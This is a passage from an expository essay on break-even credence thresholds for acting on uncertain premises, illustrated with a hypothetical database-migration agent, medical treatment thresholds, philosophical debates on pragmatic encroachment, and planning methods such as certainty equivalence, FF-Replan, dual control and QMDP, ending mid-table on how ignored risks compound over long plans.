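The right-hand side is the *break-even threshold*, the credence at which the two options are equally good. It depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain. If the loss equals the gain, the threshold is 0.5. If the loss is 100 times the gain, the threshold is 100/101, or about 0.990, and if the loss is 10,000 times the gain, the threshold is about 0.9999.

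Skipping the backup saves 2 hours if the database is a test copy and loses 497 hours if it is live, so the threshold is 497/499, or about 0.996. The agent's credence of 0.98 is too low, so it should make the backup. If a mistake took up 50 hours, the loss would be 47 hours and the threshold 0.959, so the agent could skip the backup. A quicker backup raises the threshold, because skipping it saves less time. If the backup took six minutes, the agent would need a credence of 0.9998 to skip it, even though a mistake would still take up 500 hours.

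Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* sets out a version by Pauker and Kassirer, in which the doctor assigns a utility to treating and to not treating, both for a sick patient and for a healthy one. Here g is the benefit of treatment to someone with the disease, and l is its harm to someone without it. The thresholds differ widely. Malaria is lethal and needs quick action, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

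Someone who wants an agent to use a particular threshold can work backwards from the formula to find the penalty for a mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a language model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. With g = 1 and l = t/(1 − t), the break-even threshold is t. For a threshold of 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points, and for 0.5 it loses 1. The paper recommends stating the threshold in the instructions, because no fallible model can do best at every threshold without being told which one applies. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), many earlier training methods built in one fixed attitude to risk, and a previous attempt to train models on stated thresholds failed to make their behavior vary with the threshold.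 This second paper presents a training method meant to fix that.

### One premise, several thresholds

The migration agent may need "it is a test copy" for more than one decision. Suppose it can also migrate at noon instead of waiting until night. This saves 6 hours if the database is a test copy, but leads to 14 hours of dealing with complaints if it is live. The threshold for this decision is 14/20, or 0.7. With a credence of 0.98, the agent should rely on the premise when it chooses a time to migrate but not when it decides about the backup. If it used a single threshold for both decisions, 0.95 would lead it to skip the backup, and 0.996 would make it wait until night unnecessarily.

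An agent that worked out g and l afresh for every decision would save little effort, since it would be doing an expected-utility calculation in another form. It saves effort when a designer calculates the threshold once for a whole class of actions, so that the agent only has to compare its credence with a stored number. The designer must get the losses roughly right, which is hard for an *irreversible loss*, an outcome that no later action can undo. Raising the estimated total loss from a mistake from 500 hours to 5,000 moves the backup threshold from 0.996 to 0.9996, and distinguishing those two credences takes a great deal of evidence.

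### When to check first

Often the agent can find out whether a premise is true before it acts. Suppose a perfect check costs k. The agent checks, then relies on the premise if it is true and takes the safe alternative if it is false. Compared with relying on the premise unchecked, this avoids the loss l whenever the premise is false, so it is better when

(1 − c) × l > k

For the migration agent, the left-hand side is 0.02 × 497, or 9.94 hours. But the agent could also make the backup without checking, and checking first is better than that only when c × g > k, which here means the check must take less than 1.96 hours. If the database's owner can give a reliable answer in 15 minutes, asking first means the whole job takes 1.29 hours on average, compared with 3 hours when the agent makes the backup without asking. The *value of information* is the expected gain from checking before acting,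 minus the time the check takes, and here it is 1.71 hours.

If the agent can check first, there are two thresholds instead of one. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the medical version, which also comes from Pauker and Kassirer. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, tests first between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. For the quarter-hour check, the lower threshold is k/g, or 0.125, and the upper one is 1 − k/l, or 0.9995. So when a quick check is available, the agent needs a credence of 0.9995, rather than 0.996, to skip the backup without checking.

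Most real checks are imperfect, and an imperfect check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* applies this to a test for tuberculosis. If a patient is so likely to have the disease that even a negative result would leave the probability above the treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. The migration agent could look for an order dated this morning. If it finds one, its credence falls to 0.73, as in the earlier example, and it makes the backup. If it finds none, its credence rises to 0.998, just above the threshold of 0.996, and it skips the backup. The search is worth up to 52 minutes of its time. If a mistake took up 5,000 hours, the search would be pointless, because neither result could raise the agent's credence to the threshold of 0.9996.

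### Should belief depend on the stakes?

On several philosophers' accounts, the credence required for belief itself rises with the stakes. Weatherson's *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?* quotes a condition from Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, that someone is justified in believing a proposition only if it is rational for them to prefer as if it were true. To explain such conditions, Weatherson and Dorit Ganson proposed that believing something is having a high enough credence to act as if it were true, and that the decisions at hand determine how high is enough. On this view, Sarah stops believing that the sandwich on the right is almond butter when her allergic nephew arrives, although her credence stays the same.

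Ross and Schroeder argue that this view faces the same objection as the Lockean thesis, since someone who only called a falsehood probable can still count as believing it. The view also makes beliefs depend on things that have nothing to do with their truth. Suppose Sarah is eating alone, and likes almond butter better than tuna and tuna better than peanut butter. As her preference for almond butter over tuna fades, she has less to gain by taking the sandwich on the right, until her credence is no longer high enough. She then stops believing that the sandwich is almond butter just because her tastes have changed.

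Propositions that affect no decision are a further problem. Ross and Schroeder's example is the proposition that, when Salvador Dalí painted *The Persistence of Memory*, his moustache was twice as wide as Cleopatra's nose was long when she met Mark Antony. Nobody gains or loses anything by relying on this, so any credence, even zero, is high enough for belief. The same is true of its negation, so people would believe both. Weatherson's version avoids this result by requiring a credence above 0.5. Ross and Schroeder reply that 0.5 is still too low, because someone who knows that an American penny has a 0.5005 chance of landing heads would have to believe that the next such penny tossed by a Lithuanian xylophonist will land heads.

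The example of Sarah's fading preference counts against deleting a premise whenever the stakes change, rather than keeping it and overriding it in the dangerous decision. It doesn't count against using the break-even formula to make decisions. If Sarah barely prefers almond butter, it makes sense to take the tuna, just as it makes sense to spend six minutes on a backup. The problem with idle propositions also applies to planners. An agent that used only the formula could settle both a premise and its negation while neither mattered. Requiring a minimum credence of, say, 0.9 to settle anything would prevent this.

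Schroeder (2017), in *Rational Stability under Pragmatic Encroachment*, considers which stakes should count when someone forms a belief. He compares a belief to a long-term strategy, which is worth adopting if the thinking it saves outweighs the expected losses from all the worse choices it will lead to. A single dangerous decision matters little, because the person can set the belief aside for that decision. But the belief that you aren't allergic to penicillin needs stronger evidence from the start, because a mistake could harm you whenever you need an antibiotic, and using an alternative is little trouble. Similarly, a designer who sets the threshold for "it is a test copy" should consider every later step that will use the premise, including wiping the old server. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, also let practical factors shift a kind of threshold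 for belief, but deny that these factors affect whether a belief is epistemically justified.

### When credences move with the stakes

On a rival view, the threshold stays fixed and the credence changes. In *Credal Pragmatism*, Gao argues that people's minds work this way. When her nephew arrives, it would be natural for Sarah to say that she is less confident than before about the sandwich, and odd to say that she is just as confident but no longer believes it. Gao also cites psychological experiments as evidence that people become more confident when they need to reach a conclusion quickly, and less confident when they are anxious to avoid mistakes.

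An agent that worked this way would accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Schroeder gives the example of a woman who must decide on Friday whether to queue at her bank or come back on Saturday, when it may be closed. She could lose her home if she gets this wrong, so while she is deciding, her credence that the bank will open on Saturday is only, say, 0.90. After the bank closes on Friday, nothing depends on the answer, and her credence rises to 0.95 without any new evidence. Before closing time, she will pay 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bank stays shut on Saturday. Afterwards, she will pay 95 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it opens. She has then paid $1.05 for two tickets that together are certain to bring in only $1.

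Gao reports a similar result by Katherine Rubin, who argues in *Total Pragmatic Encroachment and Epistemic Permissiveness* (2015) that not all epistemic notions can depend on a person's interests. Gao accepts that these credences fall short of ideal rationality but defends them as reasonable for people with limited time and energy.

Beddor, in *Shifty Evidence and Shifty Books*, replies that a reasonable person can also suffer such a loss by forgetting evidence. Suppose you see your colleague Constance enter the office and accept a bet that she parked on Main Street, where she would have parked only if she is in. A bookie then gives you a drink that makes you forget seeing her. The bet now looks worse, so you pay a penny to cancel it, and you have lost money without doing anything irrational. Bradley (2024), in *How to lose your memory without losing your money*, answers that forgetful people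 who know about the whole series of bets can protect themselves. They can work out that they used to be more confident, and trust their better-informed earlier selves. Someone whose credence fell because the stakes rose can't do this, since trusting the earlier self would mean taking the risk that the lower credence was supposed to prevent.

An agent with constant credences can still lose money if its settled premises change. Schroeder describes Sam, who rides a Ferris wheel with a steady credence of 0.98 that her seatbelt would hold if she leaned out. She believes it would hold when she is at the bottom, where she could fall only four feet, but not when she is at the top. At the top, she will pay 2 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the belt would fail. At the bottom, she treats it as settled that the belt would hold, so she will pay 99 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it would. The two tickets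 together cost $1.01 and pay $1 whether or not the belt would hold.

Schroeder notes that Sam would escape this loss if her credence alone guided her choices, but then her belief would play no part in her planning. She could also avoid the loss by using the break-even formula. The second ticket gains her 1 cent if the belt would hold and loses her 99 cents if it would not, so she should rely on her belief only if her credence is above 0.99. Sam loses money because she sets her threshold by her height above the ground instead of by the bet she is offered. An agent can avoid both kinds of loss if it changes its credences only in response to evidence and sets its threshold by the decision it is making.

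### Huang's simulated doctors

The break-even formula compares acting on a premise now with a safe alternative, but sometimes the only alternative is to wait for more evidence while things get worse. Huang (2022), in *A Normative Comparison of Threshold Views Through Computer Simulations*, tested several threshold rules in that situation. Simulated doctors had to diagnose patients who each had one of 5 to 15 diseases, and each disease had its own treatment. The doctors knew from the start how common each disease was. Each disease was represented by a coin with a different bias. At each of up to 100 time steps, the doctor saw one toss of the coin for the patient's disease and updated by conditionalization.

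Meanwhile, the patients' risk of death rose. The right treatment divided that risk by a number between 1.5 and 2.5, and the wrong one raised it halfway to 100%. Each case involved one to five patients with the same disease, and the number of patients set the stakes. The doctor's score was the expected number of survivors. Huang compared five types of doctor, running each 3,000 times at each of the eleven difficulty levels.

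| Type of doctor | Diseases considered | Credence needed to treat |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, full list | All | 0.9 |
| Stakes-sensitive threshold, full list | All | Typically 0.85 for one patient, rising to 0.95 for five |
| Fixed threshold, short list | The 4 most likely | 0.9 |
| Fixed threshold, stakes-sensitive short list | The 2 most likely for one patient, rising to 6 for five | 0.9 |
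| Certainty, stakes-sensitive short list | The 2 most likely for one patient, rising to 6 for five | 1 |

The doctors who waited for certainty did worst at every combination of stakes and difficulty. They never treated anyone in 75 percent of their trials, or in 97 percent of those with five patients. They could hardly ever reach a credence of 1, because a series of coin tosses rarely rules out a bias completely. A shorter list made certainty easier to reach but was more likely to leave out the true disease. With one patient, these doctors acted in 63 percent of trials, but 38 percent of the time the true disease was not on their list.

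Huang's scoring also penalized inaction heavily. By the last step, an untreated patient's risk of death was between about 0.86 and 0.98. Giving the wrong treatment when the risk was 0.2 raised it to 0.6, which was still better than never treating the patient. Waiting for certainty is clearly a bad rule when delay is this deadly. The result gives little guidance for the database migration, where the safe option takes two hours and a mistake wastes hundreds.

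The other four types had similar average scores, but the best type depended on the problem. With five or six diseases, all four decided quickly, and the doctors with full lists had a small advantage when there was only one patient. With 14 or 15 diseases, the doctors with short lists scored considerably higher because they decided much sooner. In hard cases with one patient, the doctors who considered only two diseases were the least accurate of the four types but had the highest scores.

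Raising the threshold with the stakes sometimes backfired. Doctors who did this with a full list of diseases were more accurate in high-stakes cases when they reached a decision, but they often ran out of time. Their overall accuracy, which includes the trials where they never decided, fell as the stakes rose. By the break-even formula, the extra caution was misplaced. Having five patients instead of one multiplies both the gain from the right treatment and the loss from the wrong one by five, so their ratio stays the same and the doctor has no reason to wait longer. Huang notes that such caution might help where errors are penalized much more heavily.

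Huang concludes that a simple threshold rule is unlikely to do well across many kinds of problem, while a rule flexible enough to do so might be too complicated to save much effort. The choice of 0.9 was arbitrary, and Huang accepts that other settings might change which rule does best on which problems. The simulation also made things easier for the doctors than in practice, since they knew every possible disease, its true frequency and the stakes. It did not penalize doctors for extra computation, even when they tracked 15 diseases, so it tested how well the rules balance speed against accuracy but not how much effort they save.

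### What a threshold guarantees

Designers may also want to know how often an agent's premises will be true when it acts on them. Suppose a company wants at least 99.6 percent of the databases that its agent migrates without a backup to be test copies. It could let the agent skip the backup only when its credence that the database is a test copy is at least 0.996. In *Probably Approximately Knowing*, Zamir and Moses (2020) prove that a rule like this works under *local-state independence*. This condition requires that whether the agent acts be independent of whether the premise is true, given everything the agent knows at the time.

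In their example of how the rule can fail, an agent chooses at random between two actions, A and B, with equal probability. Just before it acts, its credence in "I will not do A" is 0.5. So whenever it does A, its credence meets a threshold of 0.5, but the proposition is false. The rule can also fail in more natural cases, such as when the action is sending a message and the premise is about how the recipient will respond. The rule is safe if the agent's information fully determines whether it acts, or if the premise is about the past or present. "It is a test copy" is about the present, so the rule works even for an agent that chooses its actions partly at random.

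The guarantee also depends on accurate credences. In Zamir and Moses's model, the agent's credence is the true probability of the premise given what the agent has observed. A real agent needs good *calibration*, meaning that the probabilities it assigns to premises match how often those premises turn out true. If the agent has a credence of 0.996 that each of a group of databases is a test copy, but only 95 percent of them are, a threshold of 0.996 will not give the company the rate it wants.

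An agent can reach a target rate without meeting the threshold every time. Zamir and Moses describe Alice and Bob, who should fire together in at least 95 percent of the cases in which Alice fires. Each message between them has a 0.1 chance of getting lost. Alice sends Bob two messages, and he fires if at least one arrives, which has a probability of 0.99. He also sends back "yes" or "no" to say whether he will fire. Alice fires whatever she hears, so in 0.9 percent of cases she fires after a "no", when she is certain that Bob won't. They still reach the target, with a rate of 0.99. If she held back after a "no", the rate would rise to 0.99899.

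Zamir and Moses's main theorem explains why this works. Under the same independence condition, the probability that a premise is true when the agent acts equals the agent's average credence in it when it acts. Alice's credence that Bob will fire is 1 after a "yes" (probability 0.891), 0.99 if his reply gets lost (0.1) and 0 after a "no" (0.009), which averages 0.99. An agent can fall just short of the threshold almost every time. With a target of 0.95, its credence could be 0.9495 in 99 percent of cases and 1 in the rest. Large shortfalls must be rare, though. If the premise is true with probability 1 − ε² when the agent acts, then the agent's credence is at least 1 − ε with a probability of at least 1 − ε. For example, if the premise is true 99 percent of the time, the agent's credence is at least 0.9 in at least 90 percent of cases.

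A target rate is therefore less demanding than the break-even threshold. The company's agent could reach 99.6 percent if half of the backups it skipped were at a credence of 0.999 and half at 0.993. But at 0.993, a migration takes 4.49 hours on average without a backup, about an hour and a half longer than with one. Even if the agent met the target exactly, four of every thousand databases it migrated without a backup would be live.

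## How do planning programs behave when they fix their assumptions?

A break-even threshold tests one premise for one decision. Many planning programs skip that test and fix a class of assumptions in advance, such as that every action will have its usual effect. On some problems this makes no difference to the plan, and on others it is disastrous.

### When fixing an assumption does no harm

Suppose a program heats a room that is 4 degrees too cold. Each unit of heating warms the room by 1 degree, and draughts then change the temperature by a random amount that averages zero. The program's cost is the square of the remaining temperature error plus the square of the number of units it used. If it uses u units, its expected cost is

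(4 − u)² + u² + v

where v is the variance of the draughts, here the average of their squares. The program can't change v, so its best choice is u = 2 however draughty the room is. A program that assumed there would be no draught at all would also choose 2. Draughts raise the expected cost from 8 to 8 + v but don't affect the decision.

This is a simple case of *certainty equivalence*, a property the economists Herbert Simon and Henri Theil established for plans with many steps. In *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, Theil (1957) showed that under certain conditions the best first action is the one a planner would choose by setting every unknown to its mean. The program can take that action, observe the result, and plan again from new forecasts.

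Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, set out the conditions under which a program can plan as if it knew the future and then replace the unknown future values with its best forecasts. Costs must be quadratic, as they are in the example. The dynamics must be linear and the noise additive, which means that the next state is a weighted sum of the present state, the action and the noise. Hansen and Sargent also assume that the noise is normally distributed. QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence* checks the result by solving one such problem at 80 levels of noise. The expected cost rises with the noise, but the best response to any given state stays the same.

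*Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) attributes this to how noise enters the costs of later steps. One part of those costs is proportional to the noise, so it averages out to zero. Another part depends only on the noise, so no action can change it.

The assumption that there will be no draught would fail any credence threshold, because the program's credence in a draught of exactly zero is practically zero. The assumption is harmless only because the program would choose the same action if it planned with the full range of draughts.

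### What happens when a condition fails

Suppose a program is penalized 9 points for each degree a room is too cold, 1 point for each degree it is too hot, and nothing for heating. The draught is equally likely to warm or cool the room by 1 degree. A program that plans from the average draught heats the room by 4 degrees, and its average penalty is 5 points. Heating it by 5 degrees would reduce the average penalty to 1 point, because the room would never be too cold. The penalties in the database migration are also unequal.

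Linearity matters because, without it, the effect of an average can differ from the average effect. Suppose the wind always blows at 10 kilometres an hour, from the east on half of all days and from the west on the rest. The average wind is zero, but wind from either direction cools the room. A program that planned from the average would prepare for still air, although the wind blows every day.

Noise can also multiply the effect of an action. Suppose, with the original costs and no draughts, that each unit of heating warms the room by either 0 or 2 degrees, with equal probability. The average is still 1 degree, so the certainty-equivalent choice is still 2 units, with an expected cost of 12. Using 1.33 units lowers the expected cost to 10.7. William Brainard made this point about economic policy in 1967. In his one-period model, a central bank that is unsure how strongly interest rates affect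 the economy should move them by less, according to *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), from the Reserve Bank of Australia. When several effects are uncertain, the best policy can be either more or less aggressive. Certainty equivalence can still hold with random multipliers in other kinds of problem. *Semilinear Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves this for one class.

Hansen and Sargent extend the theorem to a planner that distrusts its own model. This planner still first plans as if it knew the future, but then uses deliberately pessimistic forecasts instead of its best ones. It plans from premises it doesn't believe, like the cautious agent that accepted that every database was live.

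### Planning for one outcome and replanning after surprises

Certainty equivalence works only for quantities with meaningful averages. An agent that copies a database table may produce a good copy or a corrupted one, and the two have no useful average. Programmers therefore often use *determinization*, which replaces an action's uncertain outcomes with fixed ones so that an ordinary planner can handle the problem.

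Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) built the best-known example, FF-Replan, around FF, a fast planner for problems without chance. They tried two ways of removing chance from a problem. Suppose copying a table works with probability 0.80, times out with probability 0.15 and corrupts the table with probability 0.05. *Single-outcome determinization* keeps one outcome, usually the most likely, so the program plans as if copying always worked. *All-outcomes determinization* turns the action into three, "copy and succeed", "copy and time out" and "copy and corrupt", and lets FF choose whichever one the plan needs. In both versions, FF finds a plan for the simplified problem, and FF-Replan follows it until something unexpected happens, then makes a new plan from the current state.

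FF-Replan won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition, in 2004, although most of the other entries reasoned with the probabilities. Each program had up to 30 attempts at each problem. The winning version, which kept only the most likely outcomes, reached the goal in all 30 attempts on 13 of the 20 problems. The all-outcomes version did not officially enter the 2006 competition, but when Yoon and colleagues ran it on that year's problems, it had the highest success rate in five of the nine domains and the second highest in the other four. In a game about catching balls, it succeeded more than twice as often as the official winner, but its successful attempts took 588 actions on average, compared with 20 for the winner.

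Yoon and colleagues attribute these results partly to problems in which failures were easy to recover from. In several of them, a program had to stack blocks and sometimes dropped one on the table, but could pick it up again. In a harder version, putting down a block could set off an explosion that made the goal unreachable. The single-outcome version succeeded in 3 of 30 attempts at this problem and the all-outcomes version in 5. No other program succeeded, so reasoning with the probabilities did not help here either.

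Keeping only the most likely outcome can also make an easy problem look impossible. In one travel problem, each journey ended with an action that had a very small chance of working, so the program had to keep trying it until it worked. The version that kept only the most likely outcome assumed that the action always failed, so it found no plan and never reached the goal. The version that kept all the outcomes reached the goal in all 30 attempts.

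### Problems on which replanning fails

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, asked which problems a replanner can't solve as well as a planner that keeps the probabilities, and called these problems *probabilistically interesting*. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), a blog post about their analysis, explains the conditions informally. There must be more than one way to reach the goal, and the agent's choices must affect which one it follows. There must be a dead end, a state from which the agent can't reach the goal. At some point, one action must be more likely than another to lead to that dead end, while both offer some chance of success.

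Little and Thiébaux give the example of a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Anyone who hears a call for help will put the ladder back, but climbing down without it carries a 40 percent risk of a fatal fall. A program that keeps only the most likely outcome treats the climb as safe, so it plans to climb. An all-outcomes program looking for the shortest plan does the same, because it can choose the outcome in which the person doesn't fall. The all-outcomes program plans to call for help if each outcome has a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. The penalty is zero for a certain outcome and about 0.51 for a safe climb. Adding the penalties along a plan is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total is the one most likely to go exactly as written.

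A planning program that compares only the probabilities of single outcomes can choose the worse plan. Suppose one road leads to the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in a crash. Another road has four possible outcomes, each with probability 0.25, and all of them lead to the goal. The program compares 0.5 with 0.25 and takes the first road, where it crashes half the time, because it never adds up the probabilities of the different ways of succeeding.

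Replanning offers little protection against failures that can't be undone. Suppose a robot has to cross a quarry and can take a safe route in 20 minutes or a short one in 5. The short route has five narrow points, and at each one the robot has a 10 percent chance of falling to the bottom, where nobody can recover it. Both versions of FF-Replan plan as if the robot will pass every narrow point, so they choose the short route. The robot's probability of surviving it is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. The program replans only when an outcome differs from its plan, which doesn't happen here until the robot has fallen.

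If a fall only meant that the robot had to try the same point again, at a minute per attempt, the same program would do well. The robot would need 1/0.9 attempts per point on average and would take about 5.6 minutes in all. When a fall is permanent, the short route is better by the break-even formula only if falling is worse than taking the safe route by the equivalent of less than about 22 minutes, and losing a robot is usually worse than that.

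Yoon and colleagues suggested two improvements. In *policy rollout*, the program simulates each possible next action many times, letting FF-Replan choose the later actions, and picks the one with the best average result. A prototype did significantly better than plain FF-Replan on the 2006 version of the exploding blocks. In *hindsight optimization*, the program draws a random future in which it knows the outcome of every action, and finds a plan for it. It repeats this many times, then takes the action that came first in the most plans. This method would still send the robot in the quarry by the short route, because the robot never falls in 59 percent of the random futures, and in those the program chooses the short route.

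Later replanners keep improving their first plan while time allows, but Schmalz notes in *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees* that they still can't guarantee an optimal result. Schmalz proposes a replanner that uses methods from operations research to provide such guarantees.

### Why a fixed assumption removes the reason to check

In the previous section, asking the database's owner took 15 minutes and cut the expected time for the migration from 3 hours to 1.29. An agent that has settled "it is a test copy" expects the migration to take 1 hour if it starts at once and 1.25 hours if it asks first, so it doesn't ask. Its calculations can't show that a check or a backup would be worthwhile, because they leave out the only case in which either would help.

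A program that fixes its assumptions may not prepare for them to be wrong, as one of the 2004 competition problems shows. A driver could take a road with spare tires along the way or one without any, and a flat tire without a spare ended the journey. A program that assumes no flat tires has no reason to prefer the road with spares. Both versions of FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 of 30 attempts, while one of the other programs reached it in all 30.

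Around 1960, the control theorist A. A. Feldbaum observed that a controller acting on an uncertain process must both steer it toward a goal and probe it to learn how it responds. He called this *dual control*. Suppose the heating program's dial has no labels, and turning it by one unit is equally likely to warm or cool the room by 1 degree. The average effect is zero, so a certainty-equivalent program plans as if the dial did nothing and never touches it. The room stays 4 degrees too cold, at a cost of 16 per step. If there are no draughts, a program can learn which way the dial works by turning it a tenth of a unit. This adds only 0.02 to the expected cost of the first step and lets the program reduce the cost of the next step to about 8.

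Taking account of uncertainty only in the current step does not solve this problem. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) compares the certainty-equivalent controller with a "cautious" one, which minimizes the expected cost of the next step and acts less when uncertainty is greater. Suppose the program estimates that turning the dial by one unit warms the room by 1 degree, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a variance of 98. The certainty-equivalent program turns the dial by 2 units and the cautious one by only 0.04. If the draughts have a variance of 1, the program's uncertainty about the dial falls from 98 to about 0.25 after the large turn, but only to about 85 after the small one. With still greater uncertainty, the cautious controller practically stops acting and learning, which control theorists call the *turn-off phenomenon*.

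The certainty-equivalent program learned more here, but it didn't choose the larger turn in order to learn. A planner has a reason to experiment only if it looks at least two steps ahead and considers what it will know at the second step. Klenske and Hennig show that the resulting equations have no closed-form solution even for a two-step problem with one unknown number, although a program can approximate the answer by random sampling.

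Sometimes a planner can safely stop experimenting. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives an explicit solution for single-input controllers that prepare for the worst case. While data are scarce, the controller adds a random element to its actions to learn more. Once it has enough data, it acts as if its estimates were exact. The controller resembles an agent that settles a premise only after investigating it.

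Acting on estimates can be right even when a different action would teach the program more. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study a model in which the certainty-equivalent action has the lowest immediate cost. They show that this action remains the best if the expected future cost doesn't depend on the current action. Extra information then has no value for later decisions. In the standard linear problem, actions don't affect how accurately the program can estimate the state, so the program has no reason to probe. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) considers problems in which the accuracy of observations depends on the state. For example, a robot whose camera works better at close range may have a reason to move closer.

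### QMDP: assuming the uncertainty will disappear

A planner can keep its probabilities and still undervalue checking. In 1995, Michael Littman, Anthony Cassandra and Leslie Kaelbling described an approximation called QMDP, which starts from a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. For each state s, the program works out the expected total cost Q(s, a) of taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards with full knowledge of the state. It then averages these costs using its credences b(s):

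Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) × Q(s, a)

and takes the action with the lowest result. QMDP takes today's uncertainty into account but assumes that all of it will disappear after one action, whatever that action is.

In the database migration, QMDP gives the correct expected times for migrating at once, making a backup and asking the owner, and asking is the quickest at 1.29 hours. But if the agent can also wait for a minute, it waits, because QMDP assumes that after a minute the agent will know whether the database is live. The job would then take 1 hour for a test copy and 3 hours for a live database, which gives an expected time of 1.04 hours, or about 1.06 with the minute added. After the minute, the agent knows no more than before, gets the same figures, and waits again.

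A QMDP agent never asks the owner, because it expects to learn the answer without asking. QMDP needs far less computation than planning with full belief states, and it works well when ordinary actions soon reveal the truth. It is a poor choice when the agent can learn the truth only by taking an action that has no other purpose.

### Planning to observe

Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez developed a robot planner that still fixes assumptions but gives the robot reasons to gather information. It plans in *belief space*, so each step leads from one belief state to another. A goal can be a credence, such as being at least 95 percent confident that a cup is in the cupboard. If the robot must know where a cup is before grasping it, looking for the cup becomes a necessary step in the plan, like opening the cupboard door.

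To keep the search manageable, the planner assumes that each observation will be the most likely one. The robot then acts, updates its belief state with what it actually observes, and replans if necessary. This is determinization again, applied to how the robot's beliefs will change. In a 2013 paper, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez demonstrated the approach in simulation and on a real robot that had to move several objects without knowing exactly where they were.

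Suppose the migration agent planned this way and needed a credence of 0.996 to skip the backup, but had only 0.98. It would look for a step that could raise its credence. A search of the tables for an order dated this morning will most likely find none, and that result would raise its credence enough. The agent plans to search and then migrate. If it finds an order, it replans and makes the backup.

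This works only because the designer chose a suitable threshold. If the agent needed a credence of just 0.95, it would already meet the goal and skip the search. The chance of finding an order would not affect this decision, since the planner considers only the most likely observation. Full belief-state planning, which a later section covers, also counts the benefit of unlikely observations.

*Don't Plan for the Unexpected* (Andersen, Bolander and Jensen, 2013) presents a planner that ranks possible situations and outcomes by how plausible they are, without using probabilities. In the paper's example, a woman stands at the top of a dark basement staircase and will probably trip if she walks down without light. There is a switch beside her, but the bulb may be broken. A *weak* plan might succeed, such as walking down in the dark. A *strong* plan is certain to succeed, and she has none because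 she can't replace the bulb. The sensible plan is to flick the switch, expecting the light to come on, and then go down. The paper defines such a plan as one that succeeds if every action has its most plausible outcome.

Their planner also represents what the agent expects to find out. For instance, a woman who believes her bank account is empty considers paying for a beer by card. She expects to see the payment fail without being sure why, because the card reader might be faulty. If the payment goes through, she will know there was money in the account. The planner separates what an agent can't see now from what it hasn't yet had a chance to see. Someone who has shaken a coin under a cup doesn't know which side is up, but can predict that they will find out by lifting the cup.

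A ranking shows which outcome is more plausible but not by how much. A safe crossing is the most plausible outcome at every narrow point in the quarry, so the simplest kind of plausibility planning accepts both the short route and the safe one. The ranking would be the same if the chance of a fall at each point were one in a million.

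## Do ignored risks add up over a long plan?

The robot in the quarry faced a 10 percent risk at each narrow point, which is too large to ignore. Much smaller risks can do the same damage if a plan contains enough of them. Suppose a company asks the migration agent to permanently delete 1,000 old databases, one after another. For each one, the agent has a credence of 0.999 that it is an unused test copy. The agent ignores every risk of 0.001 or less, so it settles the premise each time and deletes the database.

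### How the total grows

Let ε be the risk of a loss at each step, given that all the earlier steps went well. The agent gets through the first step safely with probability 1 − ε, through the first two with probability (1 − ε)², and through all n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n. The probability of at least one loss is therefore

1 − (1 − ε)^n

If an agent ignores an independent risk of ε = 0.001 at each step, the chance that at least one of these risks occurs is about 1 percent after 10 steps, 9.5 percent after 100 and 63 percent after 1,000. It passes one half at step 693. If some of the ignored risks are smaller than ε, the chance is lower. The arithmetic is the same as for a conjunction of independent premises, but the agent is less likely to notice the problem because it settles the premises one at a time and never considers all 1,000 together.

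The formula assumes that every step brings a new risk, that a loss is permanent, and that the agent never rechecks a premise. If the company could restore a deleted database in ten minutes, the agent would still delete one live database on average, but would lose only ten minutes. If a second look caught nine out of ten live databases before the agent deleted them, the risk at each step would fall to 0.0001, and the total risk after 1,000 steps would be 9.5 percent.

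### One premise used a thousand times

Now suppose the agent has a single database with 1,000 tables and deletes one table per step. Every step relies on the same premise, that the database is a test copy, and the agent's credence in it is 0.999. The steps are either all safe or all harmful, depending on whether the premise is true, so the probability of a loss is 0.001 after the first step and still 0.001 after the last.

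The amount the agent could destroy can grow, though. If each table of a live database holds half an hour of somebody's work, deleting one table destroys half an hour of work, and deleting all 1,000 destroys 500 hours. With a 0.001 chance that the database is live, the expected loss from deleting them all is half an hour. An agent that deletes 1,000 separate databases, each with the same chance of being live and half an hour of work in it if it is, has the same expected loss. But this agent will probably destroy at least one live database, usually one or two, and the chance that it destroys six or more is only about 0.06 percent.

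Which plan is worse depends on how much loss the company can tolerate. If even one lost record is unacceptable, the separate databases are about 630 times as risky. The single database is riskier if the company can tolerate losing a few hours' work but not 500 hours' work.

Many plans rely on both shared premises and premises specific to one step. Suppose all 1,000 steps rely on the premise that the agent is connected to the test network, and 100 of them each rely on an additional premise of their own. The agent has a credence of 0.999 in each premise, and the premises fail independently. The plan then relies on 101 premises, and the probability that at least one is false is 1 − 0.999^101, or about 9.6 percent.

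| Plan of 1,000 steps | Separate premises | Chance that at least one is false |
|---|---|---|
| A new premise at every step | 1,000 | 63% |
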